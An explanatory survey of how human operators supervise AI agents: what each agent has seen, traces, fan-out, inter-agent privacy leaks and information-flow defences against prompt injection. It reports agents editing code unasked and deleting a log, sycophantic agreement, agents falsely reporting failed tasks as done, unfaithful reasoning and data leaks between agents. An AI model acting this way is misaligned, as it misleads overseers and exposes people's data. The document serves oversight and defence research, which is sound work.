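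Developers lost track more easily when they and the agent worked at the same time. One wrote part of a fix while the agent was writing the same part, and had to reject the agent's version. Another was reading a test log when the agent ran new tests without being asked, which deleted the log. The agent changed code after 38 per cent of prompts that did not ask for code changes. Several developers waited for the agent to finish, which kept their understanding of the code accurate but lost the benefit of working in parallel.

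The agent tended to agree with whatever a developer had just said, so its replies did little to correct mistaken beliefs. An agent's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the operator is right. One developer lost confidence in the agent because it reverted a change as soon as the developer called it wrong. Another got more from it by asking open questions, such as whether a change had any negative consequences, and learned of unnecessary checks in the code.

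All the participants worked for one company, which promotes AI tools to its staff, and most had never used Cursor before. The model is also old, and newer agents may need less correction.

### When the agent misses what the operator believes

An agent can also misjudge the operator by treating a request as correct when it rests on a mistake. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose program stops with an error saying that it cannot find a software package. The user thinks the package is missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment (a separate set of installed packages), so reinstalling it changes nothing. A helpful agent would check which environment is active.

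Ruan and colleagues had software engineers read 100 real coding sessions from the SWE-Chat collection. In 47 of them, the user's instruction was incomplete, incorrect or both, and following it literally would not have completed the task. The engineers attributed 25 of the 47 to the user's limited view of the project and 17 to the user's preferences, experience or expertise.

| What the agent did with a flawed instruction | Sessions |
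|---|---:|
| Followed it literally | 22 |
| Asked for clarification but kept to the user's mistaken view of the problem | 16 |
| Recognised the gap and acted on it | 9 |

The sample included only sessions longer than eight turns, so it may over-represent sessions in which something had gone wrong. The annotators could also read the whole session at leisure. Even so, a question from the agent was not a reliable sign that it had found the problem.

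The benchmark itself, also called BASIS, has 390 constructed cases from software, education, culture and personal preferences. Ruan and colleagues describe the agent's problem in terms of probability. If o is what the user has seen, g is the request, τ is the history of the interaction and b is a belief the user might hold, then

P(b | o, g, τ) ∝ P(τ | o, g, b) P(b | o, g).

In words, a belief is more probable if it fits what the user saw and asked for, and if it would explain what the user did before. A user who has installed the package twice and never checked the environment probably does not suspect the environment. The formula only describes the task, and the models do not calculate it.

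In one condition, the researchers asked each model only for a solution. In another, they asked it to first infer the user's belief and background, then use them in the solution. They ran this second condition both with and without a history of ten turns. The table gives the average solution score across the four subjects, out of 100.

| Model | Solution only | With inference of the user's belief | With inference and ten turns of history |
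|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

More reasoning alone does not explain the gain from inferring the user's belief. A general instruction to think step by step brought GPT-5.6 Sol to only 26.0 and Qwen3.8-27B to 20.7. The history helped far more. However, a language model wrote the histories to contain evidence of what the user believed, and real sessions may contain less. Qwen3.8-27B graded all the answers, including its own. On a sample of 300, its scores for solutions matched human experts' scores 83 per cent of the time.

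An agent can competently solve the wrong problem. In one case, a cook tried to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, thinking it worked like a stock cube. One model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it blend, while GPT-5 explained that the paste needed a different preparation. The first answer resembles the low premise resistance that Chao and colleagues found, except that the cook's belief was wrong from the start rather than out of date.

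The same prompt can help agents that work together. When Ruan and colleagues told agents in HiddenBench to consider what the other agents might know and think, the score rose from 67.4 to 75.3 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 71.5 to 79.2 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Operators can state their beliefs instead of leaving the agent to infer them. In a further test, Ruan and colleagues found that solutions generally improved when they gave models the user's actual belief, and got worse when they supplied beliefs and backgrounds taken from other cases. "Reinstall the package, because I think it is missing" therefore gives an agent more information than "reinstall the package", since the agent can first check whether the package is missing. If Grigorev had written that the archive was only for comparison and that its state file described the live platform, the agent would have had a reason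 to leave the current file in place.

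## Keeping track of what each agent has seen

Operators must notice their beliefs about an agent before they can state them. This mostly takes attention when there is only one agent, but working with several requires record-keeping because the operator needs a separate estimate of what each one has seen.

### Two ways to be wrong

Let K_i(t) be the set of facts in agent i's context at time t, and let E_i(t) be the operator's estimate of that set. A fact here is any statement that could affect the work, including a rule or a saved note. The estimate can be wrong in two ways:

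wrongly credited facts = E_i(t) \ K_i(t)

overlooked facts = K_i(t) \ E_i(t)

The backslash means "everything in the set on the left that is not in the set on the right".

An operator who wrongly thinks an agent has seen a fact usually doesn't mention it. For example, they might not repeat a rule against editing the payments service, and the agent then edits it. An operator who doesn't realize an agent has seen a fact more often misdiagnoses its behavior. If an agent keeps restarting services because of an instruction in an old note, the operator may rewrite the request several times before finding the note. An operator may also ask an agent for an independent review without knowing that it has already read the first agent's conclusions.

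### Four agents and six facts

Suppose the lead agent in the timeout task has finished 22 of the 30 services and given the other eight to a subagent, the editor. In separate sessions, a reviewer checks the finished changes and a writer updates the documentation. In the table, "known" means the fact is in the agent's context and the operator knows it, and "absent" means the fact is missing and the operator knows that. The other two labels mark the operator's errors. "Credited" means the operator thinks the fact is in the agent's context when it is missing, and "overlooked" means the fact is there but the operator doesn't realize it.

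| Fact | Lead | Editor | Reviewer | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current maximum in limits.md (60) | Known | Known | Known | Overlooked |
| Ask before touching the payments service | Known | Credited | Credited | Absent |
| Leave the shared default alone | Known | Known | Absent | Absent |
| 22 services are finished | Known | Absent | Known | Credited |
| The failing search test is an old fault | Known | Absent | Absent | Absent |
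| Saved note: restart a service before testing it | Overlooked | Absent | Overlooked | Overlooked |

The operator gave the payments rule to the lead agent and wrongly assumes that it reached the editor and the reviewer. They also think the writer knows that 22 services are finished, but they announced this only in the lead agent's window. They don't know that the writer has opened limits.md, or that three of the sessions loaded an old note at the start. These three wrongly credited facts and four overlooked ones leave 17 of the 24 cells correct.

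Next, the harness compacts the lead agent's history. The summary keeps the maximum, the progress and the decision about the shared default, but drops the payments rule and the remark about the search test. The operator doesn't revise their estimate.

A colleague then lowers the maximum in limits.md to 45. The operator hears about it and tells the lead agent. The operator assumes that the lead agent will tell the editor and that the reviewer will see the new value in the file, but neither happens.

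| Stage | Credited | Overlooked | Cells right, out of 24 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| After the compaction | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| After the file change | 7 | 3 | 14 |

The payments rule is the most dangerous row, though the totals don't show this. After the compaction, no agent has the rule, but the operator believes that three do. Each belief makes the others seem safer, because the operator expects the reviewer to catch any mistake the editor makes.

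The fall in overlooked facts is also misleading. The operator thought the writer had no value for the maximum. Now that the writer's 60 is out of date, the writer lacks the current maximum, so the cell changes from "overlooked" to "absent", but the writer will still put 60 in the documentation. A usable table therefore records the value and when the agent read it ("60, read at 10:40") instead of a yes or no.

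Operators can limit such a table to standing rules, permissions and values that other people may change, and look up other facts when something goes wrong. Nobody could fill it in for every fact, because eight agents and 30 facts already make 240 cells, and any step can change one.

### The exact request and the trace

The best evidence of what an agent can see is the request the harness sends to the model. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code can log every request, including the whole conversation history, but leaves this off by default. An operator who turns it on can store the requests as separate files, which are complete, or inside the log, where the harness cuts each request at 60 KB and blanks out the model's earlier reasoning. At four characters to a token, 60 KB is about 15,000 tokens, less than the 22,225 in the short login-bug session. A rule missing from the log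 may therefore have been in the part the harness cut.

If the operator has the complete request, they can search it for "payments" and fill in a cell of the table in seconds, though they should also look for other wordings of the rule. The request doesn't include anything the provider adds on its own servers. It also doesn't show whether the model used the rule, or whether a file has changed since the agent read it.

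A trace covers a whole run rather than a single step. Claude Code's tracing, which is in beta, links each of the operator's messages to the model calls and tool calls that followed. It also nests a subagent's calls under the call that started it, so the operator can see which agent did what. But by default the trace leaves out the text of prompts, the details of tool calls and their output, so it shows the order and timing of events but not the information each agent received.

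OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an industry standard still in development, reflects the same choice. Software that follows it records the model's name and may record token counts, but it includes the input messages, system instructions and tool definitions only if someone opts in. It may also filter or shorten the messages. This caution is reasonable because prompts often contain personal data, but an organisation that opts in only after an incident may find that its earlier traces don't show what the agent saw.

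Even a complete trace doesn't show what is still in the context. OpenClaw's *Context* explains that the harness can drop old tool results from what the model receives without changing the transcript on disk.

### Lists of sources and context displays

A list of the sources each agent has read, with their versions, is the quickest way to find out which agents need to know about a change. Concord keeps such a list automatically. Without such a tool, an operator can build the list from a trace that includes tool details, adding a file hash or the project's commit number for each reading. When limits.md changes, for example, every agent listed with the old version needs the new value. The list doesn't cover anything the operator said in chat, and an entry doesn't prove that the text is still in the agent's context.

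Current products offer parts of this. In Claude Code, the /memory command shows which instruction files and saved notes the harness loaded at the start, which would have led the operator to the note about restarting. OpenClaw lists the files it inserts into the prompt and shows the size of each file next to the size of the part it inserted. By default it inserts at most 20,000 characters from one file and 60,000 in total. The operator can see that OpenClaw shortened a file, but has to open the file to check whether the missing part contained a rule.

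Context displays mainly show how much space each part of the context takes up. OpenClaw's reports, for example, give sizes and the largest contributors but not the full prompt. Even the sizes can be misread. A sample Claude Code display in *Understanding Claude Code's /context command* (2026) gives a total of 17,000 tokens but also lists 82,000 tokens for external tools. The other categories in use add up to 17,000, so the total evidently excludes the tools, probably because the harness had not loaded their full descriptions. Someone who glanced at the list might think the agent had seen all of those descriptions.

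A display can also show that "messages" take up 1,200 tokens, but an operator can't tell from that count whether the messages include the payments rule.

### Compaction notices

When Claude Code compacts a session, the terminal shows the message "Conversation compacted" but doesn't show the summary being written or what was lost. The operator can use the rules Anthropic publishes for each kind of content to work out some of what was lost.

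| Content | After compaction in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged |
| The project's main instruction file and saved notes | The harness loads them again from disk |
| Rules that apply only to certain files or folders | Gone until the agent reads a matching file |
| Skills that the agent has used | Loaded again, up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total, with the oldest dropped first |
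| Everything said in the conversation | Depends on the summary |

When the notice appears, the operator should mark as uncertain every fact that exists only in the conversation. In the example, the operator would have put a question mark next to the payments rule in the lead agent's column. Moving the rule to the main instruction file would have kept it in the lead agent's context, and the editor and reviewer would normally have loaded that file too.

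An operator with several sessions open may miss the notice. Claude Code's telemetry marks the model calls that perform a compaction, so the operator can later check when each one happened.

### Task boards

Screens that show several agents at once mostly display the agents' progress. Anthropic's Claude Code has a view that lists every background session, its state and whether it needs input. In agent teams, an experimental feature, several sessions work together and can share a list of tasks marked as pending, in progress or completed.

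A shared task list shows who is working on what, which matters when two agents might edit the same file. It is weak evidence of what the agents know. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* warns that task status can lag because agents sometimes fail to mark their work as completed. The lead agent's conversation does not carry over to its teammates, so a teammate can claim the task "update payments" without having received the rule about it.

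Some entries can also make an agent seem better informed than it was. When a teammate submits a plan for approval, Claude Code approves it in the lead agent's session as soon as it arrives, without the lead agent reviewing it. An approval is therefore not evidence that the lead agent looked for problems. A message marked as sent has reached the recipient's mailbox file but may not yet have entered its context. Messages go to one teammate at a time, so a correction sent to the editor does not reach the reviewer.

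The next table applies each instrument to four of the errors in the example.

| Instrument | The editor never received the payments rule | The lead agent lost it | limits.md has changed | The old note is loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact request | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trace with full text | Yes | Not reliably, as the original message is still there | No | Only if it covers the opening input |
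| Sources with versions | No | No | Yes, when compared with the file | Yes, if it covers files loaded at the start |
| Context display | No | No | No | Shows that notes are loaded, but not their text |
| Compaction notice | No | Shows only that it may have | No | No |
| Task board | No | No | No | No |

Together, the exact request and the list of sources reveal all four errors. These two records also take the most effort to set up, while the screens operators look at most often reveal almost nothing about these errors.

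### Asking an agent what it can see

Asking the agent is easier, and some operators have their agents end every turn with a short summary of the work so far. The founder of a company building a product for this problem argues in *The Coordination Problem in Human-Agent Teams* that asking often fails. The agent may be a subagent that the operator cannot reach, or its session may have ended and its context been lost.

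When the agent is available, the operator can question it, but how useful the answer is depends on the question. If the operator says "Quote the instruction about approvals and say who gave it," the model can copy text that should be in its context now, and the operator can search the request or the trace for the same words. An answer to "Why did you skip the stock service?" is harder to check, because the operator is asking what influenced an earlier action. The model writes a new explanation, largely from the same session record that an outsider could read, and the operator may have no text to check it against.

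Quotation can also fail, because a model may miss a line in a long context or produce a plausible version of one that isn't there. A correct quotation is good evidence that the text is present, while "I have no such instruction" is weaker evidence that it is missing. The question also becomes part of the context. If the operator asks "do you remember that payments needs approval?", the agent has the rule from then on, even if it didn't before. The question may be a useful reminder, but it can't show whether the agent already had the rule. Yue's questioning of the OpenClaw agent had this problem.

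There is more reason to doubt a model's account of what influenced its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The hint was in the context throughout, so the models could presumably have quoted it on request even when they left it out of their reasoning.

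That study examined reasoning written before the answer, whereas an operator usually asks for an explanation afterwards. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the operator's situation. He forced an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said it was an accident. When he also planted a matching pattern in the model's earlier internal activity, it more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes gave a reason for it. The model's answers therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, but the experimenter could make them false by changing that activity. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named a planted concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even under the best conditions.

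Both studies used models from 2025, and newer models may report on themselves more accurately. But evidence from 2026 about simpler reports is not encouraging. Xu and colleagues' agents, for example, reported completing nearly every calendar task they had failed.

| Question to the agent | What a good answer is evidence of | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Which services need approval before an edit?" | The agent can find and use the rule now | Compare it with the operator's own copy |
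| "Quote the line that gives the maximum, with the file and the time you read it" | The text is in the context | Search the trace, then open the file |
| "Did you see my message about payments?" | Very little, because the question supplies the answer | Search the exact request |
| "Why did you skip the stock service?" | One possible explanation | Repeat the step without the suspected text |

Repeating the step without the old note is the only one of these checks that tests whether the note caused the odd decision. Chen tested GLM-5.1 this way. An operator can do the same on a smaller scale by restoring the session to the point before the decision, removing the note and running the step several times, since the results can vary.

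### Pausing to compare answers

None of these methods measures the operator's own estimate. Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique for a similar purpose in aviation. The experimenter freezes a flight simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the displays and asks the pilot questions such as where the other aircraft are. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's data to see what the pilot had understood, which may differ from what the pilot feels they know.

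An operator could adapt the test as follows.

1. Write five to ten questions about standing rules, current values and finished work, without giving away the answers.
2. Pause the agent between two steps, at a moment that the operator did not choose, and save the exact request.
3. With the terminal hidden, write down what is true and what the agent will answer.
4. Put the questions to a copy of the session, so that they don't enter the working agent's context.
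5. Compare both sets of answers with the saved request and with the sources themselves.

The operator has to give two answers to each question because an operator can know the task without knowing what the agent knows. In the running example, the operator knows that the maximum is 45 and is wrong only about whether the reviewer knows it. The test might go as follows for the reviewer after the file change.

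| Question | Operator's prediction | Reviewer's answer | Saved request | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the maximum timeout? | 45 | 60 | Contains 60 | The reviewer has an old value |
| Which services need approval? | Payments | None | Has no such rule | The operator credited it wrongly |
| What comes before testing a service? | Nothing special | A restart | Contains the old note | The operator overlooked the note |
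| How many services are finished? | 22 | 22 | Contains the number | The estimate is right |

The operator predicted one of the four answers correctly. Unlike a general feeling of having lost track, each wrong prediction also points to a remedy. If the reviewer's answer contradicted a fact plainly stated in its saved request, the problem would be that the model wasn't using its context.

This test suits agents better than pilots in one respect, because a pilot may forget things while answering, whereas an agent's next request will be the same after an hour's wait. The files may change during the pause, so the operator should record their versions when it begins. Nobody appears to have validated the test with coding agents, and four questions are far too few to produce a meaningful score. Its main use is to find particular errors before they cause damage.

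### How many agents one person can follow

Researchers who study how people control robots, among them Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and Jacob Crandall, estimated the number that one person can handle. They called it fan-out:

fan-out = unattended time / interaction time + 1

Unattended time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it ready to work alone again. If an agent can work unattended for 20 minutes and each interaction takes 5, the operator can attend to four others in the meantime, so one operator can handle an estimated 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents. If each interaction takes 10 minutes, the estimate falls to 20/10 + 1 = 3.

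This is an upper limit. With five agents at 5 minutes each, the operator is busy for the whole 25-minute cycle, so any delay leaves an agent waiting. With three agents, the operator is busy for 15 of the 25 minutes and has some time to handle surprises. The formula also assumes that the agents' tasks are independent, which is often false when agents edit the same program.

The time it takes to switch between agents lowers fan-out further. Suppose the operator needs 3 minutes to recall what an agent has been told before starting a 5-minute interaction. Each interaction then takes 8 minutes, and fan-out falls from 5 to 3.5, so in practice the operator can handle three agents.

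In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell simulated people controlling several drones. They included the time that drones spent waiting because the operator was busy, was getting reoriented or had not noticed that a drone needed help. This reduced the predicted number of drones that one operator could control by up to 67 per cent, and the operator's loss of situation awareness was the main source of waiting. AI agents are very different from drones, but they also can't get help from an operator who doesn't realise that they need it.

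Unattended time is also harder to define for agents. An operator can see that a robot needs attention when it stops moving, but an agent that has lost the payments rule keeps producing edits. It is safer to define unattended time as the longest the operator is willing to let the agent run before checking its work than as the time until the agent next asks a question. The second definition would give the most reckless agent the longest unattended time, and operators following the formula would then run more agents like it. Claude Code's traces record how long each turn lasts and how long each tool call waits for a permission decision, so operators can base the other figures on measurements instead of guesses.

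Operators can't keep up by reading everything their agents read and write. *Context Divergence*, a page on a personal wiki, gives a hypothetical example of eight agents that each write about 300 tokens every 45 seconds, or 3,200 tokens a minute in total. That is about 1,900 to 2,600 words a minute, roughly ten times as fast as most adults read. The example leaves out the files and tool output that the agents read, which are usually longer than what they write.

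Most accounts of supervising several coding agents come from practitioners describing their own work. The essay *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026) reports that its writer can handle about three to four agents, depending on task difficulty, and has to reload a mental model at every switch. In one example, the writer plans a two-hour session with three agents and allows half an hour to review each one's output. The fan-out formula would permit five agents on those figures (120/30 + 1), so the lower number is consistent with the idea that switching takes effort. The essay recommends narrowing the tasks before reducing the number of agents, and says that losing confidence in one's own reviews is the sign of having too many.

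Anthropic likewise advises starting with three to five teammates, but its reasons are token costs and coordination among the agents, not the operator's limited attention.

In *Agentic Drift*, Sverre, a developer who runs five to eight agents at once, describes the table's first kind of error from experience. He remembers seeing a feature and assumes that the branch he is merging has it, when an agent actually built it in a different workspace. He calls this a "phantom dependency". His agents also wrote three versions of the same function because none could see the others' work, and one proposed change removed a cache that another relied on. Working out what to merge took him longer than building any single feature. He still thinks running agents in parallel is worth it, as long as he merges their work every few hours, which also leaves him less to remember about each branch.

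Controlled research on this kind of supervision is at an early stage. *ParallelPilot* (2026) presents a tool for coordinating and monitoring parallel coding agents, which users rated on such things as ease of use and how much the agents' work overlapped. Ratings can show whether a tool makes supervision feel manageable. To find out whether it makes operators' estimates of what each agent can see more accurate, researchers would also have to compare those estimates with the agents' actual contexts.

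## Sharing context without exposing secrets or trusting bad input

Agents make poor joint decisions when they don't share what they know, and Cognition first proposed solving this by sharing full traces. But wider sharing has two risks. A private fact can reach someone who should not have it, and false or hostile text can influence every agent that reads it. An assistant that arranges an employee's medical leave faces both risks. It needs the doctor's certificate, which the employee's manager should not see, and it may open a web page with hidden instructions for agents to forward what they know.

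*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this second danger to models failing to separate instructions from data. The operator's request and the web page both reach the model as text, so it may treat a sentence on the page as an order. This is known as prompt injection. If the agent repeats that sentence in a summary, the next agent receives it from another agent and has even less reason to doubt it.

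### Judging whether a flow is appropriate

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), type and the terms under which it is shared. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may share with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see. Labelling the data "secret" or "public" would miss this difference between recipients.

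Suppose an employee asks the assistant to arrange three weeks off for surgery. In every row below, the assistant is the sender and the employee is the subject. The judgements reflect norms that many workplaces share, though laws and policies differ.

| Recipient | Type of information | Terms | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR officer | Doctor's certificate | Only for approving the leave | Yes |
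| HR officer | Doctor's certificate | For use in the next performance review | No |
| Manager | Dates of absence | For arranging cover | Yes |
| Manager | Diagnosis | For arranging cover | No, unless the employee agrees |
| Payroll | Dates and type of leave pay | For paying the employee correctly | Yes |
| Covering colleague | List of unfinished work | For taking over the work | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in their terms. The sender and the subject also matter. The employee is free to tell the manager about the operation, but an HR officer who did so would be breaking a confidence. If another patient's letter is in the same folder by mistake, the assistant is not allowed to send it to HR with the employee's certificate.

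Developers can use the theory to work out what to ask about each flow, but someone has to supply the norms, and people disagree about them. In the benchmark that Sharma and colleagues use, GPT-5 judges each flow from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very private to unconcerned, and the benchmark then weights the three answers.

### Choosing the right recipient and channel

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can follow such norms while working together. In one scenario, an HR agent plans redundancies with a manager and a finance agent, and must not reveal that an employee is on protected leave. The benchmark has 160 scenarios from eight sectors, and each scenario has three to five agents.

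Every agent starts with three kinds of facts: those it may share publicly, those it may share only by direct message, and those it must keep secret. It can post to the whole group or write to named recipients. Posting a direct-message fact to the whole group is an error, even if the right colleague reads it.

Another model, GPT-5.2, scored the conversations on four measures. GPT-5 achieved the best result of the six models tested.

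| Measure, from 0 to 1 | What it covers | GPT-5, ordinary instructions | GPT-5, best method |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Disclosure | Sharing permitted facts with the right agents in the right channel | 0.751 | 0.776 |
| Inquiry | Asking the right agent for missing facts | 0.216 | 0.288 |
| Efficiency | Getting the needed facts early | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Critical privacy violations (lower is better) | Revealing restricted facts | 0.081 | 0.055 |
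| **Combined score** | | **0.526** | **0.621** |

The combined score is a geometric mean, so one weak result pulls it down sharply. For example, results of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.52. A combined score of 0.62 therefore does not mean that 38 per cent of the secrets leaked. GPT-5 lost most of its points on inquiry. Across all the models, in 79.8 per cent of the cases where an agent failed to ask properly for a fact it needed, it had not asked anyone.

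The best method added a "coach", a separate call to the same model before each turn that worked out what the other agents knew and wanted, and warned of privacy risks. With Llama 4 Maverick, this cut the violation rate from 24.3 to 6.7 per cent without reducing disclosure, which rose from 0.613 to 0.672. However, the agents had an explicit list of what to share and what to withhold, an advantage few working agents have. The models tested all predate 2026, and newer ones may do better.

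### Leaks inside a group of agents

Checking only the final answer misses what agents send each other. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) describe a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to the agent verifying the booking, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation. They tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business. The median scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three.

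| Where a sensitive field appeared without being needed | Share of runs |
|---|---:|
| Final output of a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output of a pair of agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the pair | 68.8% |
| The pair's shared memory | 46.7% |

In 41.7 per cent of runs, the pair's messages or memory contained leaks even though their final output did not. The definition of a leak is strict and includes any unneeded field that one agent passes to another in the same system, even if no outsider reads it. Such copies still matter when they end up in logs or when one of the agents is open to attack.

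El Yagoubi and colleagues included attacks in half their scenarios, but these barely affected the leak rate. Messages leaked in 69.3 per cent of the runs without an attack, so most of the leaks came from agents passing on more than the task required. A smaller test of four agent frameworks, also without attacks, found rates of only 28 to 35 per cent. The paper attributes the gap to the attacks in the main experiment, but its own breakdown contradicts this. The rate evidently depends heavily on the set-up.

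The usual defences did little for internal messages. In tests without attacks, filtering the final output cut leaks in that output from 48 to 1 per cent but left internal leaks at 31 per cent. Telling the agents to protect privacy lowered output leaks to 19 per cent and internal leaks to 29 per cent. Filtering the messages and shared memory cut internal leaks from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, but completed tasks also fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent, mostly where the agents had a legitimate need to share. A developer would have to write that filter's list of the fields each channel could carry. A filter that only looks for patterns such as card numbers would miss most leaks, because 82 per cent were paraphrases, such as a remark that a patient was being treated for diabetes.

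### Whether longer conversations leak more

Sharma and colleagues studied agents that represent different people and talk to each other about a task, such as negotiating with a landlord. Each agent had memories of its own user. Among the seven open models they tested, those that shared more of the necessary facts also leaked more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct shared 45.6 per cent of what the task needed and leaked 4.7 per cent of what it should have withheld, while Llama 3.1 8B shared 24.5 per cent and leaked 0.8 per cent. Even a low leak rate can expose several facts, because the average user profile held 147. If 100 of them were off limits, a rate of 4.7 per cent would expose about five.

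Leakage rose up to threefold when the conversation went from one turn to six, but *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that task length had only a weak effect on leaks. That benchmark tests single agents, which may explain the difference. Unlike an extra step spent opening files, an extra turn of conversation gives someone another chance to ask for more information.

Sharma and colleagues found the link between helpfulness and leaking by comparing different models, whose agents had to work out for themselves what was appropriate to share. In SOTOPIA-TOM, coaching improved disclosure and privacy together. Both findings may hold, because a model that shares freely may also share the wrong things, yet improve at both disclosure and privacy when someone gives it a clear policy.

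### Published traces and finished documents

The records an operator needs to diagnose a failure can leak sensitive information. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) examined 315,320 encrypted blocks of model reasoning that developers had published in their session logs. They recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, including 62 API keys and 33 passwords from genuine user sessions. The developers could not read these blocks before publishing them. Some of the personal information came from the model's memory and had never been typed in the session.

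On public model-hosting sites, *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found 62 AI applications whose logs contained personal medical data and 138 whose logs contained credentials such as API keys. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a public collection of traces from failed runs, avoided most of this problem by generating its traces from public tasks in a browser with no personal history. File paths and possible identifiers were then filtered out, and every trace was inspected by hand. An organisation handling real medical-leave cases cannot avoid personal data this way, so it has to remove much more before it shares a trace.

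A finished document can also reveal what its author wanted to leave out. In an example from *Nothing to See Here* (2026), a user wanted to ask an employer for a company phone without mentioning that they had been using their own. The assistant began its reply by saying that the new version did not mention the personal phone. If the user had pasted the whole reply into an email, the employer would have learned about the personal phone.

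### How information-flow labels work

A privacy instruction or a model-based filter works only if a model detects that something is sensitive. In *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a checker that analysed what an agent read detected 70.5 per cent of the sensitive items, so even good rules could not protect the other 29.5 per cent. Information-flow control avoids this problem by labelling data at its source and enforcing the rules with ordinary software outside the model.

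Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use labels with two parts, the set of people who may read an item and whether its source is trusted. If the context contains items x_1 to x_n, its label is

readers(C) = readers(x_1) ∩ ... ∩ readers(x_n)

trust(C) = trusted if every x_i is trusted, and untrusted otherwise.

The symbol ∩ means "the people in both sets". If Ana, Ben and Cho may read one document, and Ben, Cho and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cho may read something written from both. The context is labeled with the strictest confidentiality and the lowest trust of anything in it. Whatever the model writes next gets the same confidentiality and trust labels, because the software cannot determine which parts of the context influenced it.

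Before each tool call, the software compares the label with the rule for that tool. It always allows actions without serious consequences, such as reading a file. It allows consequential actions, such as changing a record, only if the context is trusted. It allows a message to be sent if the context is trusted or every recipient is allowed to read the data.

### A refused email

Suppose the HR officer asks the assistant to book a health assessment for the employee at an outside clinic. The assistant reads the employee's personnel file, which only the officer and the employee may see, and then looks up the clinic's web page. The clinic is not authorised to read the file.

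| The assistant has read | Who may read the result | Trust | Email to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's request | Anyone | Trusted | Allowed |
| The request and the personnel file | Officer and employee | Trusted | Allowed |
| The request, the file and the web page | Officer and employee | Untrusted | Refused |

Once the assistant has read the web page, the context is no longer trusted and the clinic is not a permitted reader, so the software refuses the email. It would do so whether or not the page contained a hostile instruction or the model noticed one. The assistant could still write to the employee, who is allowed to read the file.

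The second row shows a weakness of this rule. Before the assistant opened the web page, it could have sent the clinic the whole personnel file. The rule assumes that an agent with a trusted context is doing what the officer asked. It therefore protects against outsiders who try to take control of the agent, but not against an agent that shares too much by mistake. An organisation could require both conditions for personnel files. The software would then refuse the email as soon as the assistant had read the file.

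Labels can also be too strict. The software would refuse an email that only asked when the clinic opens, because the label covers the whole context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) acknowledges that such labelling may be overly conservative, and points to work that regenerates a response using only the messages that influenced it. The problem grows over a long task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which every item ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

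The officer has several ways to get the assessment booked:

- Approve this one email after reading it.
- Endorse the web page, which means vouching for its text so that the software treats it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten jobs in it, where one endorsement replaces ten approvals.
- Have the harness keep the page out of the main context. The assistant can then pass it to a separate model that extracts the clinic's address, without reading the page itself.
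- Ask another agent, which has never opened the personnel file, to find out the opening hours.

The reliability of an endorsement depends on how carefully the officer reads the page. If they miss a hidden instruction and endorse the page, it will be labeled "trusted" and the software will let the assistant act on the instruction.

### What labels cost in completed tasks

Earlier systems with labels completed up to 30 per cent fewer tasks than unprotected agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because it allowed the unprotected agents unlimited human approvals and the labelled ones none, so they counted approvals instead. Their system, PRUDENTIA, tells the agent about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

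| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| No labels, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels added | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES, which also keeps untrusted text out of the main context | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

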